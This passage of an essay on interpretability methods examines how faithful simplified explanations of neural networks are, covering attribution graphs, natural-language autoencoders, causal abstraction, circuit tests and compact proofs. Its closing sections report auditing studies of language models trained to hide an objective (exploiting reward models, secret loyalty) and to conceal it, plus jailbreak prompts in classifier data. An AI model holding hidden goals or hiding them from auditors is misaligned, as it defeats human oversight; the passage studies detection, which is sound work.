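The penalty on feature strength also affects how many steps a calculation seems to have. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country, a version of the method with a separate transcoder for each layer found a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder put them all in layer 1, which made the graph much easier to read. But the separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, which the shorter graph cannot show. Ameisen and colleagues say that if the network really does this, the cross-layer transcoder misrepresents its mechanism.

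Graphs also show only active features, although an inactive one can matter just as much. When a prompt asks Haiku about an unfamiliar person, features for "can't answer" are active by default. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them, and Haiku answers. The graph for that answer omits the suppressed features, so it can't show why Haiku answered instead of declining. Lindsey and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented Michael Batkin. This method works if researchers already suspect that something is missing and know which comparison to make.

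Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for malicious software in a prompt with scrambled letters and irregular capitals, and the model refused. Almost every node in the graph for the scrambled words was an error term, so they could not find out what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder's training data contained little text like this, so it is likely to be least informative about unusual inputs, which are often the ones people most want to understand.

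Holding attention fixed can remove the step that needs explaining. If a story mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after the word "Aunt", a language model will predict "Sally", because its attention heads find the earlier "Aunt" and copy the word that followed it. The graph shows only that "Sally" came from an earlier "Sally", not how the heads found it, because attention is held fixed. Similarly, when Haiku chose 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the question but left out how the model identified the right date. Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many such cases.

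Physicists can calculate how little the interactions between molecules matter in a low-density gas. Researchers have no comparable formula for when holding attention fixed is harmless, so they have to judge this prompt by prompt.

### Labels that look right

Researchers usually label a feature after reading the texts that activate it most. With addition, Ameisen and colleagues had an unusual chance to check their labels, because they could run all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and see exactly when each feature was active. They found many mistakes. For instance, they had labelled one feature as being for sums ending in 5, because a 5 usually came next, but it was for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. Unlike the correct label, the mistaken one implies that the feature will be active for 7 + 8. The researchers expect their labels to be less accurate for features related to something like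 refusal, where nobody can list every case.

A feature can also have a clear label without showing anything that the network has learned. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models whose weights were random. They used automatic tests to check whether a feature's label lets another model predict where the feature will be active, and the features of random and trained models got similar scores. Even a random network has different activations for different words, so an autoencoder can find a feature for the word "during" that somebody can label correctly, although the feature describes the text more than what the network has learned.

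Readable features alone are therefore weak evidence of a mechanism. The result doesn't undermine the addition features in the same way, because a random network cannot add, and changing those features altered Haiku's answers in ways the labels partly predicted.

### Describing activations in sentences

A method from May 2026 does away with the list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use ordinary text in its place. One copy of the language model receives an activation h and writes a few paragraphs about it, z. Another copy, cut off at the layer that h came from, reads only those paragraphs and tries to reconstruct h. Training adjusts both to make the average of

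|h − R(z)|²

as small as possible, where R(z) is the reconstruction. A score of 0 means that the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and 1 means that it is perfect. The trained versions reach between 0.6 and 0.8, so 20% to 40% of the variation remains in the error term.

This avoids having to label features one at a time, and a sentence can express relations that a list of features cannot. However, nothing in the training requires the text to be true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. To discourage this, the researchers first train them on summaries of ordinary passages, and then penalize the writer for departing too far from its earlier style. Training on summaries has a drawback, because a good description of the passage helps to reconstruct the activation whether or not the network later uses that information.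 The text may therefore describe what the network has read more than what it is doing.

The explanations also contain invented details. If a passage mentions a historical dynasty, the explanation may name a king who is not in the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that such claims tend to be right about the theme and wrong about the details, and that claims which recur over several neighbouring tokens are more often true. They therefore give more weight to themes and recurring claims in reading the explanations. In Elgin's terms, the invented king might be harmless to a reader who knows that only the dynasty applies to the target, but it will mislead anyone who takes the sentence literally.

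Researchers tested one explanation of an activation in Claude Opus 4.6 by editing it. The model was writing a couplet whose first line ends "had to grab it", and the explanation of its activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", reconstructed an activation from both the original and the edited explanation, and added the difference between the two to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended its next line with the new rhyme. This supports the claim that the model had planned its rhyme. But some of the new lines were odd, and the failures may mean that part of the plan lies in other layers or tokens.

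In another case, the explanations led researchers to a cause outside the model that they could inspect directly. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the explanations suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers followed this up and found faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language.

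### The words a model is ready to say

In July 2026 another group at Anthropic published a method that reads activations as lists of single words. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, ask how a small change to an activation would alter what the model says now or later. They calculate this effect for many positions in 1,000 prompts and take the average:

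J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

Here h is an activation in a middle layer and h_final is an activation in the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The Jacobian lens multiplies any new activation by J and then applies the model's usual last step, which gives a score for every word or word piece in the model's vocabulary. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply, the high-scoring words included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

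The lens replaces all the later layers with one fixed table of numbers. This drastic idealization can hide effects that depend on context. For example, if a network outputs x1 × x2, and x2 is 1 in half of all cases and −1 in the other half, the average effect of raising x1 is zero, although raising x1 changes the output every time. Gurnee and colleagues take the average on purpose, because they want to know what an activation generally disposes the model to output, not what it does in one context. The lens is therefore a caricature in Gibbard and Varian's sense. It isolates one role that activations can play, and it is poorly suited to studying effects that reverse from one context to another.

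Only a few of the lens's words are strongly present in an activation at any time. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the part of the activation that a few such words can describe, and they admit that the number of words allowed is somewhat arbitrary. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still wrote fluently and made many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. They also got similar results when they calculated J in several other ways, which is a modest form of robustness.

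A more demanding test started from the prediction that if a model reasons with representations of what it might say, training it to say something different in one situation should change what it does in another. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when somebody interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted it, and removing the new representations largely undid the improvement.

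The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of the human brain, in which information becomes conscious when many separate processes can use it. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe several close similarities between the brain's workspace and the model's. But Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that the model has a complete global workspace. In the brain, the workspace sends signals back to the processes that feed it, but in the model information only moves forward through the layers.

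The lens scores individual words and doesn't produce sentences, so its output can't contain a made-up claim about a king. For the same reason, it can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog" if the same three words score highly for both. Unless researchers extend it, it finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. Its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise.

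## Testing whether a simplified model matches the network

When Anthropic's researchers suppressed a feature in Haiku, they had to judge for themselves whether the new answer fitted their graph. Researchers can make such a test stricter by writing the simple account as a small program. They then use the program to predict the network's output after a particular change, and count how often the prediction is right.

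### Swapping one value

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher thinks it adds a and b first and then adds c. Her simple model has one intermediate variable, the first sum. She maps this variable to part of the network, such as a group of directions in the activations of one layer. She then picks two inputs, a base (1, 2, 3), whose first sum is 3, and a source (4, 5, 6), whose first sum is 9. She runs the simple model on the base but replaces the first sum with 9, which gives 9 + 3 = 12. She also runs the network on the base, but replaces the activations in the mapped part with those from the source. The swap succeeds if the network also outputs 12.

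Researchers call this an interchange intervention. If every such swap succeeds, changing the variable in the simple model always has the same effect as changing the mapped part of the network, and the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network. Atticus Geiger and colleagues set out the general theory in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). Perfect matches are unlikely in networks trained on complicated tasks, as *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) points out, so researchers usually report

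interchange intervention accuracy = swaps with matching outputs / all swaps

The source (4, 5, 6) is a poor choice of input because each of its numbers is 3 larger than the corresponding number in the base. The table shows what the network would output if the mapped part held different quantities.

| What the mapped part holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|
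| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |

Even an output of 13 would not prove that the network had already added a and b. If the mapped part held 4 and 6 separately, swapping both would have the same effect as swapping their sum. So the researcher also has to check whether she can swap a without b.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran tests of this kind on GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model they had further trained to add three numbers, a, b and c, each from 1 to 10. For each variable, they used a training procedure to search for the 256 directions that made the most swaps succeed. Up to layer 4 they could swap each number separately, and by layer 11 they could swap only the total. In the layers between, no partial sum fitted perfectly, but a + b fitted best,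 probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can combine a with b before it reaches c. A model whose only intermediate variable was the total fitted perfectly at every layer, but it is trivial because it doesn't specify the order in which the numbers are added.

A network can give the right answers and still fail some swaps. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a network that is correct on all four inputs of a true-or-false task. The simple model has two intermediate variables, each with 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which gives 32 possible swaps. Six fail, so the network's accuracy on swaps is 81.25%. Training the network on swaps raises this to 100% without changing its ordinary answers.

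### When a fifth of the swaps fail

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an accuracy of 70% means that an account is mostly right or completely misleading. The number alone can't settle this. Suppose that 80 of 100 swaps succeed, and that a is 9 or 10 in the base input of 20 of them. The failures could fall in either of these ways:

| | 80 swaps with a from 1 to 8 | 20 swaps with a of 9 or 10 |
|---|---|---|
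| Scattered failures | 16 fail | 4 fail |
| Failures with a shared cause | 0 fail | 20 fail |

If the failures are scattered, anyone who relies on the account should expect it to be wrong about one time in five. If they share a cause, the account is reliable only when a is small, and the network probably adds in some other way when a is large. Someone who works mostly with large values of a would then get almost no help from the account, despite its 80% score.

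The wrong outputs can also show how the account fails. If the network keeps giving its original answer to the base, it isn't using the mapped part on those inputs. If it is always off by one, the account may only be imprecise. A success rate of 80% is stronger evidence on some tasks than on others. The sum of three numbers from 1 to 10 can take 28 values, so few swaps would succeed by luck. In a true-or-false task, swapping a part that does nothing will still count as a success whenever the simple model predicts that the swap won't change the answer, which may be half the time.

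Pîslar and colleagues address the problem by using different simple models for different inputs. They record which swaps succeed, assign each model a large group of inputs on which it reaches a chosen accuracy, and leave the remaining inputs to the trivial model. On a true-or-false task with 64 possible inputs, single models covered at most half the inputs with perfect accuracy, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. When they lowered the required accuracy to 80%, every model covered all the inputs, so combining models could not increase coverage.

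Selecting inputs whose swaps succeed is a sensible way to look for a shared cause, but it guarantees high accuracy on those inputs. The result would be better evidence if researchers could say what the inputs have in common and then predict which swaps would succeed on held-out inputs.

### Removing the rest of the network

Another common test examines a circuit, a set of components that researchers believe carries out a particular task. Researchers remove all the other components and check whether the network still performs the task. This resembles the elimination rule Sullivan proposed for explanations such as LIME's, but it applies to components instead of inputs.

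The most studied circuit in a language model is one that Kevin Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small in 2022. It completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with the name of the other person. To measure how well the circuit does this by itself, they compared the scores for the two names:

faithfulness = (score for "Mary" − score for "John") in the circuit / the same difference in the full network

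"Interpretability in the Wild" removed a component by replacing its activations with their average over similar sentences containing three different names, so the activations no longer indicated which name appeared twice. When every component outside the circuit was removed this way, the circuit kept 87% of the full network's preference for the right name.

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) repeated the test with small changes. The score fell when they took the replacement activations from a single other sentence instead of an average, and when they removed components at every token instead of only the tokens that the circuit leaves out. When they removed connections between components instead of whole components, the median score rose well above 100%. The last result is awkward because Wang and colleagues had described their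 circuit in terms of connections. Miller and colleagues also found that no two of seven earlier studies used the same method.

The circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across sentences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the full network rates the right name above the wrong one by 4 points on one sentence and 1 on another, while the circuit does so by 3 and 2. The average gap is 2.5 points in both cases, so the circuit scores 100%. If researchers calculate the percentages first, they get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Neither average shows that the circuit is off by 1 point on each sentence. Miller and colleagues found that scores varied widely between real sentences, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent.

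To see whether there was a right answer, Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers whose weights implement a known program. One of these computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's values with those from another input therefore changes nothing, so the connection seems irrelevant, but replacing them with zeros removes position information the network needs, so it seems essential. Earlier researchers had defined the correct circuit using zeros but searched for it using values from other inputs, so their search algorithms appeared to miss parts of it. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for both steps, all three algorithms found the correct circuit.

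So whether a component is a difference-maker, in Strevens's sense, depends on what researchers replace it with. Miller and colleagues recommend replacing it with zeros if the circuit should include whatever makes the network produce a name at all, and with averages if the researchers only want to know how the network chooses between the names. Both circuits can be correct, but a score of 87% means little unless the reader knows which question the researchers were asking.

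### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

A simplified model can match the network on every input that researchers try and still fail to match it on others. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close brackets. After "([]", for example, the next closing bracket has to be ")". The brackets came in 20 types and were nested up to 10 deep. The network's second layer mainly found the most recent bracket that was still open.

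Researchers often simplify such a layer by keeping only the directions in which its activations vary most. With as few as four of these directions, the simplified model nearly always made the same prediction as the original on patterns of brackets from the training data. On new patterns, the original was almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Someone who studied only the simplified model would think that the network generalizes much worse than it does.

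A different simplification had the opposite effect. The original model gives almost all its attention to a single earlier bracket, and Friedman and colleagues simplified it to attend only to that bracket. The simplified model matched the original well until the brackets were nested more deeply than in training. On those deeper brackets, the original got about 75% right and the simplified model did slightly better. So we can't assume that simplifying a network always makes it look worse and correct results on that basis.

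The directions in which activations vary most on familiar data may not be the ones that matter most on new data. Suppose one feature moves the activations by 10 in either direction, and a second feature, which the network needs only for unusual patterns, moves them by 1. Variance depends on the square of these distances, so the larger feature's direction accounts for 100/101 of it, or about 99%. Keeping only that direction removes just 1% of the variance, but it also removes everything the network needs for the unusual patterns. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports a similar case. A network identified an easy feature perfectly with only two directions, but it did no better than chance on a hard feature until the researchers kept at least four.

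Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps when they trained larger models to complete Java functions and then tested them on other programming languages. They suggest that the gaps may be worse when a prediction depends on applying a rule precisely, as in matching brackets, than when many nearby clues point to the same answer. If so, the gaps may be worst for the kind of behaviour that researchers most like to explain with an algorithm.

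### Several explanations for one network

Sometimes several simple models pass the same test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. The input is 0 or 1, two components A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. If researchers remove B by setting it to 0, the network still gives the right answers, so a circuit containing only A passes the removal test. A circuit containing only B also passes, as does one containing both. Preferring the smallest circuit excludes the only complete description and leaves an arbitrary choice between A and B.

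Swapping values distinguishes the accounts in this case. Suppose the input is 0 and researchers give A the value it would have if the input were 1. The network outputs 1, but an account that includes only B predicts 0. A similar swap on B rules out the account that includes only A. Statisticians call a problem identifiable if enough evidence would leave only one answer. Here the removal test leaves three accounts, and the swaps reduce them to one.

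Larger networks may not be so easy. The same paper reports that Méloux and colleagues exhaustively examined toy networks and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour. Many circuits remained even when a circuit had to be both faithful and as small as possible. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, take the same work to show that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits.

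This does no harm if the surviving explanations agree about what someone wants to know. But in the example with A and B, an engineer who believed the explanation that includes only A would wrongly expect the network to fail without A. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends that researchers report every explanation that fits, not just the one their method happened to find.

The swap test has its own weakness because researchers choose the mapping. In 2025 Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can match any network to any algorithm. Different inputs normally produce different activations, so a complicated enough mapping can work like a lookup table, finding for each swap an activation that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The network then passes the test even if it doesn't compute its answers the way the algorithm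 does. Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect accuracy this way on the task of completing sentences with names, using language models with random weights.

Most researchers allow only simple mappings, such as groups of directions. This makes the test much harder to pass by accident, but it assumes that the network stores its variables in a simple way. If it doesn't, a correct account may fail the test. Anyone reporting an accuracy figure therefore has to describe the mapping and estimate how well the same kind of mapping would do on a network that has learned nothing.

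Sun and Toneva test whether two networks use the same algorithm without first identifying that algorithm. They alter parts of one network that don't affect its behaviour on a task, which gives them several variants that should share an explanation. They then check whether the second network's activations resemble those of the variants as closely as the original's do. They first tried this on 600 transformers, each built to follow one of six known procedures, and the method picked out those that shared a procedure. Next they compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task of completing sentences with names. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average agreement was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families but 0.13 between them.

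This fits earlier studies, which found that the two families use different circuits. The method could also let researchers study a small network in place of a large one. But they would learn only that the two networks work in similar ways, so any mistake in their explanation of the small one would carry over to the large one.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to change with the pictures. The researchers had tested so many places that a few were bound to show this pattern by chance, and they had deliberately not corrected for this.

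*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers who study networks make similar mistakes, and recommends comparing each result with those from networks that have the same design but random weights. Researchers apply the same method to B random networks and calculate

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well)/(B + 1)

If researchers use 100 random networks and none scores as well as the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If seven score as well, p is 8/101, or about 0.08, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05.

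One of the paper's experiments tested BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the activations of each layer to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The classifier did much better than guessing on every layer, but never significantly better than on the same layer in random networks. When the researchers tried to identify parts of speech instead, only the middle layers beat the random networks. A classifier can learn to recognize a word such as "awful" even in a random network, for the same reason that Heap and colleagues' autoencoders found readable features there. The classifier's success on film reviews therefore doesn't show what BERT has learned, though BERT may still have learned something about them.

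In another experiment, they randomized only the later layers of a small Pythia model and kept the learned list of numbers that stands for each token. From that list alone, the same simple kind of classifier accounted for about 45% of the variation in where places are on the globe. The classifier did clearly better with the trained final layers than with the randomized ones, so training had added something to what the list already contained. Randomizing different parts of a network answers different questions, so researchers have to say which parts they randomized.

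Comparison with a random network is a weak test, as the paper acknowledges. It can show that a method has detected something that training produced, but it could not have shown whether a network adds by the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, because both descriptions fit the trained network much better than they would fit a random one.

### Agreement among false models

When no single test is decisive, researchers can look for conclusions that several different simplifications support. Gibbard and Varian recommended this for caricatures, and the biologist Richard Levins had already argued for it in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966). Levins thought that biologists could not make a model general, realistic and precise at once, so every useful model would be false in some respect. He therefore proposed studying a problem with several models that simplify it differently.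 If all the models lead to the same result, it probably comes from what they have in common and not from the details of any one simplification. His example was three quite different models that all predict that species in an uncertain environment will evolve to tolerate a wide range of conditions.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober replied in 1993 that agreement between models is not evidence in the way an observation is. If biologists knew that at least one of the models was true, any result that followed from all of them would be true. But Levins's models are all false, and they may agree because they share an error.

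In *Economic Modelling as Robustness Analysis* (2010), Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni accept that agreement between models cannot replace evidence that the causes in those models operate in the real economy. They distinguish assumptions about the causes economists want to study from assumptions economists add only to make the mathematics manageable. If a result survives when economists replace the second kind, they have better reason to think that the causes produce it, provided the replacements are independent enough not to bring in the same mistake.

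This answer seems right, and it applies directly to networks. Suppose three researchers plot the activations of the network that closes brackets in three different ways, but all of them first discard everything except the four largest directions. They may agree perfectly and all be wrong about new patterns of brackets. Likewise, agreement between a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder can't show that features are directions, because both methods assume it.

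Researchers who study networks can test a shared assumption in a way biologists usually can't, by putting the discarded directions back, running the network on unfamiliar inputs, and seeing what changes. Agreement between methods is also stronger evidence when the methods would fail for different reasons. For instance, a swap can go wrong because the mapping is too powerful, and a removal test can go wrong because another component takes over the removed one's role, so the two are less likely to mislead in the same direction.

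### Rearranging five cards

Researchers have given several conflicting explanations of one kind of toy network. These networks learn to combine members of a mathematical group, a set of operations in which doing any two in turn has the same effect as one operation in the set. For example, the 120 ways of rearranging five cards form a group. A network receives two rearrangements and has to name the single one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Modular addition is a simpler task of the same kind.

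In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda concluded that the networks use matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix to each rearrangement so that multiplying the matrices for two rearrangements gives the matrix for their combination. On this account, the network learns such matrices, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the answer whose matrix matches the product. This account extends the Clock algorithm, because a matrix can also represent a rotation around a circle.

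In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues proposed that the networks instead sort rearrangements into classes called cosets. One class might contain every rearrangement that moves the card in position 1 to position 3. If the first rearrangement belongs to that class, and the second belongs to a class that moves the card in position 3 to position 5, then the combination moves the card in position 1 to position 5. Many possible answers are consistent with a single fact like this, but enough such facts together determine the answer.

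*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with this disagreement, which Wilson Wu and colleagues had pointed out. Both explanations seemed valid, but the mechanisms they describe are inconsistent with each other. Wu and colleagues re-examined such networks, found structure that neither explanation had described, and offered a fuller account meant to reconcile the two. They evaluated this account using compact proofs, a method that Jason Gross and colleagues had introduced.

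A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee that it will be right on at least a certain share of inputs. Researchers can find the exact share without understanding the network by running it on every input, which for five cards means 14,400 pairs. With a good explanation, they can deal with many inputs at once, so the proof takes less computation while the guarantee stays close to the network's real accuracy. If the explanation is poor, they must accept a longer proof or a weaker guarantee.

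Suppose an explanation implies that the right answer always scores at least 5 points higher than any other. The researchers then work out the most that everything missing from the explanation could reduce this lead. If that is 3 points, the network must always be right. If it is 6, the proof fails, although the network may still make no mistakes.

This method can expose an omission that correct predictions hide. Suppose an explanation leaves out two components that each change the lead by up to 3 points but always cancel each other, as the two components did on long film reviews, so they have no effect on the outputs. Researchers who don't know this have to allow for the lead shrinking by 6 points, and their proof fails. To complete it, they have to discover that the components cancel and add this to the explanation.

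Wu and colleagues could not obtain a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations. For 45% of the networks they had trained to combine rearrangements of five cards, they used their own explanation to prove an accuracy of at least 95%, and did so faster than by checking every pair of rearrangements. This is strong evidence that their explanation captures most of what matters in those networks. For the other networks, it might be wrong, or it might be right but hard to turn into a proof. The earlier explanations might also be either wrong or hard to turn into a proof.

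A compact proof also guarantees how well a network performs without showing that the network uses exactly the steps in the explanation. According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger networks, where superposition adds more noise that the proof must allow for.

### Matching the steps and choosing between explanations

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate activations at each layer are close to the network's, over some range of inputs. If two networks always give the same sums but one uses the Clock algorithm and the other uses Pizza, a description of Clock can be behaviourally faithful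 to both but explanatorily faithful only to the first.

This distinction is useful but harder to apply than it looks. An explanation in which the first sum is 9 doesn't specify any activations, so researchers still have to map sums to activations, and they face Sutter's problem again. The definition also fits what Gibbard and Varian call an approximation better than it fits a caricature. A caricature that isolates one influence on the output may leave out most of what happens in every layer and still correctly predict the effect of changing that influence.

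For cases in which several explanations survive, Ayonrinde and Jaburi have collected a list of virtues from the philosophy of science. They think that an explanation with more of these is more likely to be true, other things being equal. The main ones are:

| Virtue | What it requires of an explanation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The observed results are probable if it is true |
| Precision | It makes definite predictions and rules out a lot |
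| Prior plausibility | It fits what researchers already know |
| Unification and co-explanation | It accounts for many results together, not only one by one |
| Consistency | It does not contradict itself |
| Simplicity | It has few parts, or a short description |
| Fruitfulness | It predicts results that nobody had when they proposed it |
| Falsifiability | Some possible result would count against it |
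| Being hard to vary | No small change to it would improve it |
| Lawfulness | It relies on general principles about networks |

They consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important criteria for choosing between explanations. In their assessment, circuit research does well on falsifiability but poorly on unification, because most studies describe one circuit at a time. They rate compact proofs highest overall, though Jaburi has worked on that method himself.

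Their definition of being hard to vary makes the difference between scattered and shared failures more precise. An explanation is hard to vary if no small change to it would increase

log(accuracy) − complexity

Accuracy here means the probability of the observed results under the explanation. Accuracy and the explanation's length can both be measured in bits, so that halving the probability worsens the score by one bit, as much as lengthening the explanation by one bit.

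In the example with 100 swaps, an explanation that gives each swap an 80% chance of success loses about 72 bits because it doesn't predict which ones will fail. Adding a list of the 20 failures gains almost nothing, because there are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose 20 swaps from 100, so the list takes about 69 bits to state. If the failures all occur when a is 9 or 10, a rule can replace the list. Such a rule uses one of three numbers and one of 1,024 sets of values from 1 to 10, so specifying it takes only about 12 bits. Adding the rule makes the explanation much better, and the rule also predicts which new swaps will fail.

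But these virtues are not always signs of truth. In the network with components A and B, a circuit containing only one of them is simpler than a circuit containing both, and gives the observed outputs the same probability. Someone who relied on simplicity would choose the wrong explanation, and would discover the mistake only by changing the omitted component.

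## What an inaccurate explanation of a network can be used for

For the network with two copying components, an explanation that mentions only component A is true enough for predicting the network's answers but not for changing the network. People also use explanations of language models to decide what to investigate, find flaws developers missed, and check that a model won't do something dangerous. An explanation that is good enough for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

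### Deciding what to look for

Someone who uses an explanation only to choose the next experiment can tolerate many errors, because the experiments will expose them. If one suggestion in ten is right and each takes an hour to test, finding a right one will take about ten hours on average.

While preparing data for a classifier of harmful requests, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) looked for the sparse autoencoder features that best separated their harmful examples from their harmless ones. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. They checked the examples and found that only the harmless ones contained questions, so a classifier could have done well by relying on punctuation. The label "question mark" didn't have to be exactly right, because they could confirm the problem by reading the examples. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reports that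 simpler methods can find such faults too.

The absence of a feature from an autoencoder's list is much weaker evidence. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of autoencoder on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of them reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but found only 7% to 9% of the true features. A researcher may still find something worth testing in such a list, but she can't use it to rule out features that it doesn't include.

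In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people could find a flaw deliberately hidden in a language model. They trained the model to do whatever it had learned reward models favour, even when users would not want it. Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. For example, the model added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing this, and three identified the objective. Those three had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and prompts designed to expose its objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model.

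Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) treats this experiment as a direct test of whether people can understand what is going on inside a model. It is a good test because the researchers knew the right answer and the teams did not. But it involved one model, and the successful teams had several advantages, so it is weak evidence of how much the autoencoders contributed.

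In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with an AI system as the auditor. They trained language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and then trained them not to reveal it. They used two methods for each stage, which produced 56 models. The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any was right.

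With conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool, which used another language model to write many passages for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Sparse autoencoders added little. The successes show only that the auditor formed a correct hypothesis. If it made ten guesses and one was right, it would still have to find out which one.

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could find the right evidence without helping the auditor. The auditor sometimes hardly used the tool, and sometimes failed to separate the evidence from noise or to form a hypothesis from the evidence. De Regt would expect this, because on his account an explanation's value depends on the skill of whoever uses it. The autoencoder tool also showed only features that were active on 50 general prompts, and a feature related to one country could be inactive on all of them.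 People who choose their own prompts might learn more from the same autoencoder.

How much the tools helped also depended on how a model had learned its behaviour. Tools that use a model's activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against revealing it. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. Success with flaws that researchers have implanted may therefore not carry over to flaws that a model picks up in ordinary training.

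### Recognizing harmful requests of a new kind

Smith and colleagues removed the question marks and similar clues, then compared two ways of recognizing harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2, an open model from Google. One was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a number and adds up the results. The other used only a few autoencoder features. The researchers expected the features to do better on unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier built from a few meaningful features should be less able to rely on coincidences in the training data.

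They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Many of the harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is text meant to get around a model's refusal. The jailbreaks in the test prompts were not in the training data. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful request but asked only for synonyms of its main words. The researchers measured the probability that a classifier would score a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one.

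The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A single feature could not fit even the training data. About 20 features together fit the training data but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts, although the researchers had predicted the opposite.

They then trained a linear probe on the autoencoder's copies of the activations. It scored only 0.0018 lower than a probe trained on the original activations when tested on new prompts of the familiar kind, but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar prompts. Using the copies therefore put about 2 more pairs in every 1,000 in the wrong order on familiar prompts, and about 48 more on unfamiliar ones. The error term contained information that hardly mattered until the prompts changed, as did the directions that Friedman and colleagues discarded from the network that closes brackets.

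The autoencoders failed in a reasonably fair comparison. The comparison may even have slightly favored the linear probe, which could have relied on question marks if the autoencoders' features had not exposed them. But the probe gives people little understanding. It works like de Regt and Dieks's oracle, which answers correctly without showing how. People can still use it to flag harmful requests, but they need something else to learn why it flagged an innocent one.

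### Recognizing a concept and producing it

We may know how to recognize a concept in a network's activations without knowing how to change what the network does. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested methods for detection and steering on sets of 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in two Gemma models. For detection, each method had to distinguish texts that contained the concept from texts that did not. For steering, it had to make the model include the concept while answering an unrelated request.

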